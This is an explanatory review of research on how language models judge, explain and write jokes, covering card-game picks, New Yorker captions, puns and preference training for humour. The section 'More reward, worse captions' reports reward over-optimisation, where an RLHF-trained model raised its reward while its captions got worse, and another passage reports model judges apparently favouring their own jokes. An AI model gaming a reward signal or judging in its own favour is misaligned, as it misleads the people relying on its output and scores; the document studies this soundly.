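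None of these is a controlled test of sitcom writing. In such a test, researchers would give models and professional writers the same characters and premise, have the same actors perform the scripts, and record where the audience laughed, without telling it who wrote each script. To find out what RLHF contributes, they would also need scenes from one model before and after preference training. They could then move a planted detail or change the topic, as with the wedding photograph, and see which laughs disappeared.

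## How well do current models judge, explain and write jokes?

Short jokes are much easier to test than sitcom scenes, because a person can rate dozens of them in an hour and a researcher can change a single word and see the effect. The results for judging, explaining and writing jokes differ a lot, and a poor score doesn't always mean the model lacks a sense of humour.

### Picking the funniest card

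Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players fill the blank in a sentence on a black card with a white card, usually something rude or absurd. In an online version, one player sees a black card and picks the funniest of ten white cards. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) selected 4,947 rounds that people played between November 2023 and April 2025. They left out rounds in which the player took less than ten seconds or more than two minutes.

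Between January and March 2026, five models were given the same choices: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model saw every round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time, and had to reply with only its chosen card. The prompt allowed profanity and political incorrectness.

The models picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Claude did best, and DeepSeek and GPT did worst.

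This is less damning than it looks, because people's choices in this game are evidently hard to predict, even with a great deal of data on what other people chose. Fettach and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the black card and picks whichever white card had won most often in 84,110 other rounds. It matched the player's choice 19.11% of the time. A machine-learning program that trained on the same rounds and used the text of both cards matched it 19.77% of the time.

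The most useful comparison is missing. The data contains only one player's choice for each round, so nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card. Suppose that a quarter of players would choose the favourite card in a round, and that the rest would split evenly over the other nine, with 1 in 12 choosing each. A perfect judge of popular taste would always name the favourite and would match a random player 25% of the time. But two random players would agree only

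(1/4)² + 9 × (1/12)² = 12.5%

of the time. With these invented numbers, a model that scored 18% would predict a player's choice better than another player would.

The comparison with the popularity rule still counts somewhat against the models, because some white cards reliably win and the models don't pick them often enough. But the rule drew on the results of tens of thousands of games with the same cards. The models were more like new players, who might not beat the rule either.

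The models could also match one group's taste well even if their average is low. Fettach and colleagues looked for such a group among 824 players, using survey answers on gender, sexual orientation, race, politics and place of residence. They found no sign of large differences between groups, but they had too few players to detect small ones.

### Do models share a sense of humour?

Any two of the models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with the players. They may share a taste that people don't have.

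But part of this difference would appear even if the models' taste matched the players' perfectly. In the invented example, five models that always picked the players' favourite would agree with each other 100% of the time and with the players 25% of the time. A model also chooses more consistently than a crowd of strangers. When the researchers changed the order of the cards, GPT picked the same card again 49.5% of the time and Grok 63.3%.

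The topics of the chosen cards are better evidence of a difference in taste. Fettach and colleagues had another model, Mixtral 8x7B, label every white card with its topics, and checked some of the labels themselves. The table shows the share of picks that involved four of the topics:

| Topic | Players | Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and gross-out humour | 21% | 31–40% | 24% |
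| Sex | 24% | 29–38% | 15% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity, such as race or age | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

The researchers suspect that RLHF or safety training may discourage the transgressive choices that make the game funny. The figures for politics and identity fit this idea, but those for sex and bodies mostly don't. A general reluctance to be rude would have steered the models away from all four topics, yet four of the five models chose crude cards more often than people did. Developers may train models to be careful about race and politics in particular. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether preference training contributed to these choices.

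The order of the cards also affected the choices, although a card's place in a list has nothing to do with how funny it is. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. To find out how much position and topic explain together, Fettach and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices:

P(card k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(10))]

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to ten. The score s(k) depends only on the card's position and topics, not on the black card. On rounds the researchers held back, the formula predicted Grok's choice 36.1% of the time, DeepSeek's 35.1%, Gemini's 33.9%, Claude's 24.4% and GPT's 17.1%.

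The joke in this game lies in how the white card completes the black one. A formula that doesn't use the black card still predicted Grok's choice more than a third of the time, so a fair number of Grok's choices probably had little to do with the joke. People take the same shortcut to some extent, or the popularity rule wouldn't have done better than guessing. Avoiding these shortcuts evidently isn't enough to match human taste, since GPT, whose choices depended least on position and topic, was one of the two models that agreed least with the players.

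### Cartoon captions

Earlier research on judging humour relied mostly on the *New Yorker* caption contest. In Hessel and colleagues' ranking test, a model that saw only the captions matched people at picking the editors' choice. Their other multiple-choice test, in which the model picks which of five captions belongs to a particular cartoon, is harder to pass on wording alone. One cartoon shows people with enormous mugs, and the right caption is "Can you please pass the cow?"

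The models had to pick a cartoon's caption from five options. The four wrong captions were finalists for other cartoons, so all five are polished jokes. The model that saw only the captions scored 19.4%, no better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 84.5% from written descriptions of the cartoons, and people scored 94.0% from the pictures. So by 2023 a tuned model could usually match a caption to the right scene, which requires more than knowing what a good caption sounds like. A model can sometimes do this without a sense of humour, because a caption that mentions a dog probably belongs to a cartoon with a dog in it.

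*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder version of the ranking test. It replaces an older set of reasoning tests on which the best models scored over 90%. The researchers made each new task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. In the caption task, a model reads a description of a cartoon and chooses the funniest caption. Guessing would score 10%. GPT-4o had the paper's best score on this task, at 23.0%, followed by the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 at 20.0% and o3-mini at 16.0%.

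With 200 questions, each of these scores could easily be off by five or six points, so the order of the three models is uncertain. The pattern across tasks is more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at counting objects in a long list (90.0% against 6.5%) and at sorting words in a changed alphabet (77.5% against 22.0%). But it showed no advantage on captions and was clearly worse at recognising sarcasm in Reddit posts (24.0% against 38.5%). One would expect this if reasoning models improve mainly on problems whose answers developers can check.

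These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The published results also don't include a human score for comparison. As with the card game, a score of 23% could mean that the models are bad at judging captions or that people disagree about which caption is funniest, and it probably means some of both.

### Explaining jokes

A good explanation of a joke identifies the incongruity and the second reading that resolves it, so explaining seems a more direct test of understanding than choosing. But many people can't explain jokes well. When Hessel and colleagues asked crowdworkers to explain the captions, the results weren't good enough to use, so one of the researchers wrote all 651 explanations, leaving out jokes that they didn't understand. Readers preferred the human explanations to GPT-4's about two times in three, but they were comparing GPT-4 with a careful expert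 who had skipped the hardest cases. GPT-4 might well have explained the jokes better than an average reader.

A model might also explain a famous joke correctly because the explanation was in its training text. Altering the joke can separate this kind of recall from understanding. Take a pun from Zangari and Marcuzzo's collection:

"What did the buffalo say to his son? Bison."

In the joke about what the buffalo said when his son left, the answer, "Bison", names an animal much like a buffalo and sounds like "Bye, son." If we change the answer to "Cattle", a model that recalls the original may still report that the answer sounds like a father's goodbye. To explain the altered version correctly, a model has to use the new word and notice that "cattle" names some animals but doesn't sound like anything a father would say to his son. We can't distinguish these two models by testing them on the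 original joke, because both would explain it correctly.

A model could also pass a test of spoiled puns by refusing to call anything a pun, so a fair test needs new puns that work. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 puns from websites, memory and their own invention, and rewrote each as an ordinary sentence. They then measured how well models could tell the two kinds apart, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

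Here P is the share of the model's "pun" answers that are right, and R is the share of the real puns that it finds. The best scores were 86.9% for GPT-4o, 77.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 75.0% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. Half the texts were puns, so a program that always answered "pun" would have P = 0.5 and R = 1, and would score 66.7%. The Gemini and Mistral scores were closer to that than to 100%.

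A standard test can overstate how well a model recognizes puns. After training on a well-known collection of puns, RoBERTa, an older classifier, scored 92.5% on other puns from that collection but only 64.0% on new puns from outside it, which is worse than always answering "pun". The old collection is easier because many of its puns follow the same few patterns, such as "Old ... never die" followed by a twist.

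When the models had to explain a pun by naming the two words or meanings behind it, their F1 scores rose by about three points on average, compared with prompts that only gave a definition and examples, though Mistral's model was an exception. Letting them reason freely before answering did not significantly improve their scores further on the new puns. The gain from explaining gives some support to the idea that raters should have to identify a joke's incongruity and resolution, although people may not respond to a checklist as models do.

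GPT-4o could tell a joke from an ordinary sentence fairly reliably, but it often couldn't tell a working joke from a broken one. It scored 86.9% on the test with rewritten sentences, which often changed several words and so no longer looked like jokes. It correctly rejected only a third of the puns that Zangari and Marcuzzo had spoiled with a similar-sounding phrase, because these kept everything except the word the pun depended on.

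An earlier paper, *A good pun is its own reword* (2024), tested whether models could recognise, explain and write puns. According to Zangari and Marcuzzo, the models recognised puns reasonably well but struggled to explain and write them, and often relied on memorised material.

Puns are also only one kind of joke, and one of the simplest. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) extends the comparison from traditional puns to topical jokes. A topical joke depends on facts that it doesn't mention, such as who has just resigned and why. A model may fail to explain one because the event happened after its training, even if it is good at finding second meanings. A failure on a spoiled pun is harder to attribute to missing knowledge, because everything the model needs is in the sentence.

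### Almost as funny as the top comment

The best results for writing jokes come from systems that divide the work into steps. *AI Humor Generation* (Kim and Chilton, 2025) describes one called HumorSkills, which writes captions for odd Instagram pictures in the style of Generation Z. GPT-4o first describes the picture, lists what might be funny about it, and suggests familiar situations it could stand for, such as a group project in which one person does nothing. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 80 popular comments, then writes 30 captions. Finally, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to judge this kind of humour picks the best five.

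The researchers recruited 32 people through university clubs and classes, and did not tell them that AI was involved. For each of 20 pictures, the survey showed 15 captions in random order. Five came from HumorSkills, five came from GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt, and five were the most upvoted comments on Instagram. On a scale from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"), the Instagram comments averaged 2.35, HumorSkills 2.27 and GPT-4o 2.06.

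One picture showed a guitar hanging next to a machine gun. Its top-rated comment, "American instruments", scored 3.39. HumorSkills' caption, "me picking weapons in a video game", scored 2.83, and GPT-4o's, "Which one shreds harder?", scored 2.50. GPT-4o's pun works, because a guitarist shreds by playing fast and a machine gun shreds what it hits, but the raters preferred the caption that made fun of Americans. A model can therefore get the logic of a joke right and still be less funny than a person.

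The highest-rated caption in the whole study came from HumorSkills. For a photograph of a man whose head had been cropped to a trapezoid, it wrote "minecraft character looking ahh", which scored 3.62. (*Minecraft* is a video game in which everything is made of blocks, and "ahh" is slang for "ass".)

Kim and Chilton conclude that their system was as funny as the top comments, because the difference of 0.08 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.053). If the two kinds of caption were equally funny, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5.3% of the time, but that doesn't show that they are equally funny. The 95% confidence interval for the human advantage runs from −0.001 to 0.157, so the data is consistent with no difference, but also with a difference of 0.15, equal to most of the system's lead over GPT-4o.

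To show that two things are equally good, researchers must decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that limit. HumorSkills would have passed with a limit of 0.2 points but not 0.1. The result is still impressive, but "almost as funny", which Kim and Chilton also use, describes it better.

Several details make the result less certain. The analysis allowed for differences between raters and between pictures, but not between individual captions, so another hundred captions from each source might have produced a larger gap or none. All three averages were well below 3, which the survey labelled "somewhat funny", so even the top human comments didn't amuse these raters much. Upvotes are also an imperfect guide to the best comment, because early comments have more time to collect them.

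The lead over GPT-4o is also hard to interpret, because HumorSkills wrote 30 captions and kept five, while GPT-4o supplied only five. Some of the lead may come from this selection, and some from slang the system learned in fine-tuning, rather than from its steps for observing and finding a story. HumorSkills also beat GPT-4o by 0.29 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.18 on museum art, but those tests included no human captions.

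HumorSkills was built entirely from tuned models, so preference training evidently doesn't stop a model from writing captions that young people find nearly as funny as popular human ones.

The human jokes that models are compared with also vary a lot in quality. Kim and Chilton mention an early test in which crowdworkers found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of other crowdworkers, but not nearly as funny as professionally published humour. Most people aren't comedy writers, so beating them is a much lower standard than writing a good sitcom.

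### Jokes about the news

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language software, included a joke-writing task called MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"). The software has to write a joke about each of the 300 English news headlines in the test set. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes one team's entry, is subtitled "Humor Is an Audience". The choice of audience matters as much for picking the winner as it does for writing the jokes.

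Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, took the same headlines but replaced the human audience with a language model. Nine models each wrote jokes, and Llama 3.3 70B compared every pair of jokes about the same headline, 10,800 pairs in all. It had to choose a winner, give a brief reason and tag the joke's mechanism, such as wordplay or absurdity. The researchers repeated this with 400 more varied prompts, including everyday situations and abstract concepts. Since Llama rather than people chose the winners, the results below are separate from those of the competition:

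| Model | Comparisons won, news headlines | Comparisons won, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 51.3% |
| HumorGen-7B | 59.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5% | 5.9% |

If Llama's judgments resemble people's, models differ greatly in how well they write jokes, and size doesn't fully explain the differences. HumorGen-7B beat models more than ten times as large, but Ajayi and Mitra built it themselves, so their ranking needs confirmation from someone whose own model isn't being ranked. The ranking also includes no jokes by people, so GPT-5's 84% win rate doesn't show whether its jokes are very funny or only slightly less dull than the other models' jokes.

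### Can a model judge a joke?

Ajayi and Mitra tried several ways of using a model as a judge, and most of them failed. In one, the model marked each joke from 1 to 5 on its incongruity, resolution, language and punchline, and they converted the marks into a total out of 100. The total was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and for nearly a third of the headlines, every joke got the same total. When the model gave a single score from 1 to 20 instead, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16.

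A scale from 0 to 100 spread the scores out more, but some were strange. For a headline about experts weighing in on whether body wipes work, Llama gave 87 to a rambling 161-word joke that compares the wipes to plasters for smells. It gave 62 to a shorter joke that asks whether the experts stand on a scale when they "weigh in". The researchers thought the shorter joke deserved a higher score because, unlike the first, it uses the headline's double meaning. Llama was also inconsistent, since it gave 87 to another joke on the same double meaning.

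Comparing two jokes at a time worked better, but some models seemed to prefer their own jokes. In a trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke 87.5% of the time. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT-5, whose jokes also won 84.0% of their comparisons on the headlines when Llama was the judge. It is stronger evidence for Gemini, whose jokes won only 62.6% under Llama, though five headlines is a very small sample. The researchers chose Llama as the main judge partly because it showed no such favouritism and ranked its own jokes second from last.

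A second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then judged every comparison again and picked the same winner as Llama 82.9% of the time. The two judges' rankings of the nine models put 34 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order, a Kendall correlation of 0.889. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of these two models does the judging, though this doesn't show that people would produce the same ranking.

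For that, Ajayi and Mitra had three people judge 90 pairs of jokes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha measures agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and should be 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.416 among the three people, 0.432 when Llama was added to the group, and 0.505 between Llama and Qwen. The researchers conclude that Llama agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

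The three human judges may have agreed much less than their alpha of 0.416 suggests. The researchers recorded each choice as the name of the winning model, one of nine. If these names were equally common, the disagreement expected by chance under the standard formula would be 8/9. But each judge chose between only two jokes, so two judges who tossed coins would disagree half the time, and their alpha would be 1 − 0.5/(8/9), or about 0.44. It would be slightly lower if some names were more common than others. So if the researchers applied the standard formula to these labels, their judges agreed hardly more often than coin-tossers would. The finding that Llama did no worse would then be very weak evidence that it shares people's taste.

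The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which both jokes were funny, so low agreement isn't surprising. People would probably agree more about the full set, which includes many weak jokes. That is a reason to test the judges on a random sample of pairs before trusting them.

The card game suggests a further problem. Suppose that a model's score for a joke has three parts:

score = h + m + e

Suppose a model judge's score for a joke is h + m + e, where h is how funny people find the joke, m reflects a taste that models share but people don't, and e is the individual judge's error. Adding more judges averages out e but not m. If h and m are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and e is zero, any two judges will agree perfectly, but their scores will have a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with how funny people find the jokes. A leaderboard built on those scores would partly measure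 how well each model's jokes suit the taste that models share.

Nobody has shown that this happened in *HumorRank*. Neither Llama nor Qwen took part in the card game, and a taste for crude cards may not affect how a model judges jokes about body wipes. GPT-5 may also have won because its jokes were funnier. But Llama and Qwen would also agree if they shared a taste, so their agreement can't rule that out.

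A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could draw 400 of the 10,800 comparisons at random, add some jokes by professional writers, and have several people judge each pair. That would measure, to within about five percentage points, how often Llama picks the joke most people prefer. It would also show how often people agree, the figure missing from the card game.

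## Does training on people's judgements of humour make models funnier?

InstructGPT's contractors ranked every kind of answer by overall quality, so InstructGPT is weak evidence about what would happen if raters judged only funniness. Readers of the *New Yorker* have rated an enormous number of caption contest entries for funniness, which makes that experiment possible.

### A quarter of a billion ratings

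*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings from 365 contests over eight years. (This is a different team from the one that proposed typicality bias.) Readers rate each caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions for a cartoon average only 1.82.

The researchers used these ratings to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. They kept 91 cartoons for testing. For each of the others, they drew 1,000 pairs of captions whose average ratings differed by at least three standard deviations, so few of the preferences can be due to chance. This data is much cleaner than InstructGPT's, in which most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

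They compared four ways of using the ratings:

- SFT trained the model to reproduce captions from the top 1,000 for each cartoon.
- RLHF used a reward model that picked the better-rated of two captions about 74% of the time.
- DPO trained directly on the pairs.
- Best-of-N kept the ten captions with the highest reward out of 50 for each cartoon.

Each version supplied ten captions per test cartoon. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the ten, as a group, with ten human captions, either the ten best or ten from the middle of the ranking. In a second test, GPT-4o looked at the cartoon, picked the funniest caption from each group and compared those two. The table shows how often the model's captions won, in percent:

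| Version of Mistral-7B | Whole group, against median captions | Whole group, against the top ten | Funniest caption, against median captions | Funniest caption, against the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caption training | 25.8 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 14.3 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| RLHF | 24.7 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 9.3 | 30.2 | 10.4 |
| Best-of-N | 35.7 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

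With 91 cartoons, one percentage point is about one cartoon. RLHF's apparent loss against median captions is therefore a single cartoon, and its gain against the top ten is three or four. Even best-of-N's ten-point lead in the first column could be luck. DPO's result in the third column, where the win rate more than doubles, is the hardest to explain by chance. It is decent evidence that training on people's judgements of humour can make a model funnier, at least by GPT-4o's estimate. But the DPO version still lost 70% of those comparisons, which were against mediocre captions.

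Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the captions worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, since most of the top 1,000 captions for a cartoon aren't particularly funny. Best-of-N sampling improved the group of captions as a whole but not the funniest one, which suggests that the reward model could filter out bad captions but couldn't find excellent ones.

### More reward, worse captions

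The training record for RLHF is more revealing than the final score:

| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| Wins against median captions (%) | 17.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The 24.7% win rate in the first table was the peak of its run. Over the next 40 steps, the reward rose tenfold while the win rate fell to a fifth of that peak. This is the same kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

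The RLHF run starts at 17.0% instead of 25.8% because its prompt contained only a description of the cartoon. The version without caption training got advice on writing captions, such as looking for absurd elements in the cartoon and not being too direct. RLHF helped by nearly eight points at first, but a paragraph of advice in the prompt helped about as much. The peak may also overstate RLHF's benefit, because the researchers chose which step to report using their GPT-based comparisons.

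Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in their reward model. It could sort familiar kinds of caption, but RLHF pushes the language model towards captions unlike any the reward model trained on, and its scores for those are unreliable. Humour makes this worse because a small change in wording can ruin a caption. DPO avoids the problem by training only on captions that people wrote. Best-of-N mostly avoids it too, because it keeps ten captions out of 50, so no caption can become more than five times as common as before, whereas RLHF has no such limit.

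This fits the results, but nobody tested the part about wording. The falling win rate shows that the reward model made mistakes, but not which ones. A direct test would be to change one word in each of several hundred good captions, as Zangari and Marcuzzo did with puns, and see whether the reward drops. The training may also have been unstable for more ordinary reasons.

The model's captions varied more in meaning after RLHF and DPO. On a scale where higher means more varied, the model scored 0.53 without caption training, 0.60 after RLHF and 0.71 after DPO, compared with 0.75 for the top human captions. Only best-of-N reduced the variety, to 0.49. This counts against the idea that preference training must narrow a model's range. The researchers suspect that DPO did well because its data contained many different human captions for each cartoon, which kept the training from favouring one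 type. The RLHF figure is weaker evidence, because the best version had trained for only about ten steps and had little time to become repetitive.

### What a cartoon editor preferred

Larger models did far better without caption training. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, beat the median captions 88.5% of the time and the top ten 54.4% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

Six lay raters preferred Claude's captions to the top ten 35.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a former cartoon editor of the *New Yorker*.

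These judges differ a lot in reliability. Zhang and colleagues also had them compare the top ten human captions with those ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. The editor chose the top group 94.3% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 77.5% of the time. Lay raters who saw the cartoon chose it just 57.5% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing.

Lay raters preferred captions from around 1,000th place to the top ten 42.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Claude's captions. The editor preferred them 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Claude's. The comparison is indirect, because the two tests may have used different cartoons, but both the lay raters and the editor seem to have placed Claude's captions below 1,000th out of about 6,000 entries. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, Claude's captions beat those from around 1,000th place 81.9% of the time.

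If GPT models overrate captions by other models, Mistral's win rates are probably too high. The ranking of the Mistral versions may still be right, since the bias would apply to all of them, but no human judges checked the ranking.

The editor, who almost never preferred the model's captions, explained that the human ones were "better phrased and more concise" as well as funny, and that AI tends to be too verbose. This complaint about style doesn't fit neatly with the idea that models have learned the style of comedy and lack only the sense. In a caption, though, an extra phrase often explains the joke before the reader can get it, so verbosity damages the content too. He is also only one editor, and other experts may not share his taste.

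### Aliens at the mall

The cartoon for contest 895 apparently shows aliens lost in a shopping mall. Zhang and colleagues list the winning human caption as "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" The incongruity is that somebody is shopping for a science-fiction weapon. The resolution is that a death ray could belong in either department, so the question is sensible for a visitor to a mall.

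The editors chose "Oh sure, now you look at a map." The word "now" suggests a long quarrel on the way to Earth, in which one alien kept refusing to check the route. Readers recognise this kind of quarrel from their car journeys.

GPT-4o's caption uses nearly the same idea: "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" But it states the contrast outright, so the reader has nothing to work out. It also lacks a quarrel, so any traveller far from home could say it. Claude's aliens head for the food court because they are "craving some Jupiter fries". Putting a planet's name in front of an ordinary food signals a joke about space, but the phrase has no second meaning.

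In the best-of-N caption for this cartoon, the question is what you call it when aliens invade your favourite mall, and the answer is "A takeover by outer space retailers!" The caption has the form of a riddle, down to the exclamation mark, but it has no pun, and nobody in the cartoon could be saying it. The reward model still ranked it among the best ten of 50. After DPO, the model wrote that the aliens had assumed only they could pronounce "H&M", which is at least a comic idea about aliens and shops. One cartoon can't show what is typical, but the riddle is a clear case of a reward model giving a high score to the form of a joke.

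All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers trained only 7-billion-parameter models. A larger model might learn much more from the same ratings, because it would start with better captions to choose from.

### Teaching a model to pick the better caption

A model that writes poor captions may still learn which captions people like. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the funnier of two captions for a cartoon, one from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. It was right 67.3% of the time with careful prompting and 82.4% of the time after three improvements.

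The first improvement was to the descriptions of the cartoons. GPT-4o had written these, and 23.5% of them contained errors. One described a snake swallowing its prey as a turtle facing a snake, which made it impossible to judge a caption about the snake's meal from the description. The second improvement was to add explanations of each caption by o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. An expert found that more than 85% of these explanations captured the humour.

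Neither change made much difference by itself. In separate tests, correcting the descriptions raised accuracy from 70% to 73%, and adding o1-preview's explanations raised it to 76%. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it slightly. Telling the models to judge as a particular kind of reader, such as a lawyer or a literature student, didn't help consistently.

The third improvement accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, with the crowd's favourite as the right answer. This raised accuracy to 79.4%, and adding the explanations raised it another three points. The method was supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, but the model learned from people's choices just as a reward model does. So a model could explain most captions correctly and still be poor at predicting which ones readers of the *New Yorker* would like, and training on a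 few thousand of their choices improved its predictions a good deal.

Five experts on the contest, including cartoonists and editors, averaged 78% on similar pairs. Bob Mankoff, who created the contest, scored highest, at 85%. Each expert judged only 50 such pairs, too few to conclude that the model had outperformed the average expert. On closer pairs, with one caption ranked around 30th and the other around 300th, the tuned model scored 63.2% and the experts averaged 61.6%.

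### Rewarding the reasoning

Zhou's model learned which caption people chose without having to produce a reason. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) also rewarded the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that can read pictures, in three stages. First, the models trained on discussions and guides by people who write captions. Then they learned to reproduce worked examples that describe the scene, name what is odd about it, and explain how a caption makes sense of the oddity. In one example, the cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an airline seat, and the chosen caption complains that he should have bought two seats even though he is single-celled.

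The third stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = λₐRₐ + λ_f R_f + 1[Rₐ = 1] × (λₚRₚ + λₛRₛ)

Here Rₐ is 1 if the model picks the right caption, R_f rewards the correct layout, Rₚ rewards reasoning that mentions the important and incongruous things in the cartoon, and Rₛ rewards good phrasing. Each λ is a weight. The term 1[Rₐ = 1] equals 1 when the choice is right and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no reward for a polished explanation of the wrong caption. This guards against the kind of persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied.

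The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved from 55.6% to 76.1% on Hessel and colleagues' ranking test, where 21 ordinary people averaged 65.6%. On Zhou's pairs, it scored only 62.6% when the two came from around 10th and 1,000th place, and 50.9%, about the same as guessing, when they were closer in rank.

To see what each reward contributed, Vural and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without some of the rewards. Its ranking score was 56.9% before reinforcement learning and 58.0% with only the rewards for the right choice and layout. Adding the reward for noticing what is in the cartoon raised the score to 60.8%, adding the phrasing reward instead raised it to 58.4%, and using all the rewards raised it to 64.4%. The last figure suggests that rewarding the reasoning helps, though the smaller gains could be chance. On the close pairs, the separate rewards made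 no clear difference.

### From judging to writing

A better judge of captions should help a model write funnier ones, because the model could write many and the judge could pick the best. Zhou and colleagues propose this but did not test it. The gain may be modest, because one model's captions for a cartoon probably differ less in funniness than a top-ten caption and one ranked 1,000th, so the 63.2% on close pairs is a better guide than the 82.4%. Vural and colleagues report that their models can write plausible captions without being trained to write them, but they support this with examples, not ratings.

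Analysis can also improve writing without any preference training. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first describes a cartoon and lists its incongruities, such as a contrast between ordinary and enormous coffee cups. It then follows chains of association from the odd object and writes a caption. For the cartoon with the enormous cups, the chain ran from coffee to milk to cow, and the caption was "HR says we can expense a cow now".

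To widen the chains, the system also borrows words from a database of jokes and scores each one partly by

s + s × exp(−s) × o

where s is how similar the word is to the object and o is how little their related concepts overlap. A fairly similar word (s = 0.5) with no overlap scores 0.80, and a very similar word (s = 0.9) with complete overlap scores 0.90. So similarity counts for more than opposition, even in a system built around opposition.

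Shang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 7% over other AI methods, using both automatic measures and human judges. The cow example is less impressive than it looks, because a human finalist had already written a caption asking somebody to pass the cow, and the model's training text may have included it.

The best evidence that a preference model can choose good jokes comes from the SemEval joke-writing competition, where people judged the results. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the entry that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Two Claude models and GPT-5 wrote 50 candidates for each prompt, and a preference model chose among them. Tikhonov and Ivanov had trained that model on 2,543 comparisons made by visitors to their website, Humor Arena.

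Their preference model uses 17 features of jokes, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. A language model compares two jokes on each feature, and a simple regression, fitted to people's choices, weights the answers. The preference model predicted visitors' choices 77% of the time. A language model asked directly which joke was better matched people only 37% of the time. That is worse than chance, so ties or unusable replies may have counted as mistakes.

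Tastes carried over only partly from one audience to another:

| Trained on choices by | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena visitors | 61% | 61% | 77% |

A model that had learned to predict which jokes Reddit users vote for was hardly better than chance at predicting what other people found funny. Part of the reason may be that Reddit votes also depend on when a joke is posted. Even so, preference training may work best for comedy when the raters resemble the eventual audience.

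Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that selecting good jokes is now harder than generating them. Their win is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because they also used strong models and elaborate prompts, and nobody entered a random joke from the same 50 candidates to show how much the selection added.

### When preference training adds nothing

HumorGen, the 7-billion-parameter joke writer that did well in *HumorRank*, provides the clearest negative result. Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic personas such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. The researchers used the top ten jokes for each prompt for SFT. They added 6,000 pairs for DPO, each pairing a joke from the top five with one from the bottom five.

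DPO made no measurable difference. With Llama as the judge, the SFT version had a rating of 1,128 and the DPO version 1,124. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the SFT version would beat the DPO version 50.6% of the time. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, DPO was slightly ahead. A third method, which weighted all 24 jokes by their rank, did worse, at 1,071.

Ajayi and Mitra conclude that good data matters more than preference training. But their SFT data already reflected the preferences of the judge, Llama, which had chosen the ten best jokes out of 24. Training on those jokes is much like training a model to imitate its own best-of-N selection, which leaves less for DPO to add. The experiment shows that training on the same preferences again didn't help, but it can't show what effect they had the first time.

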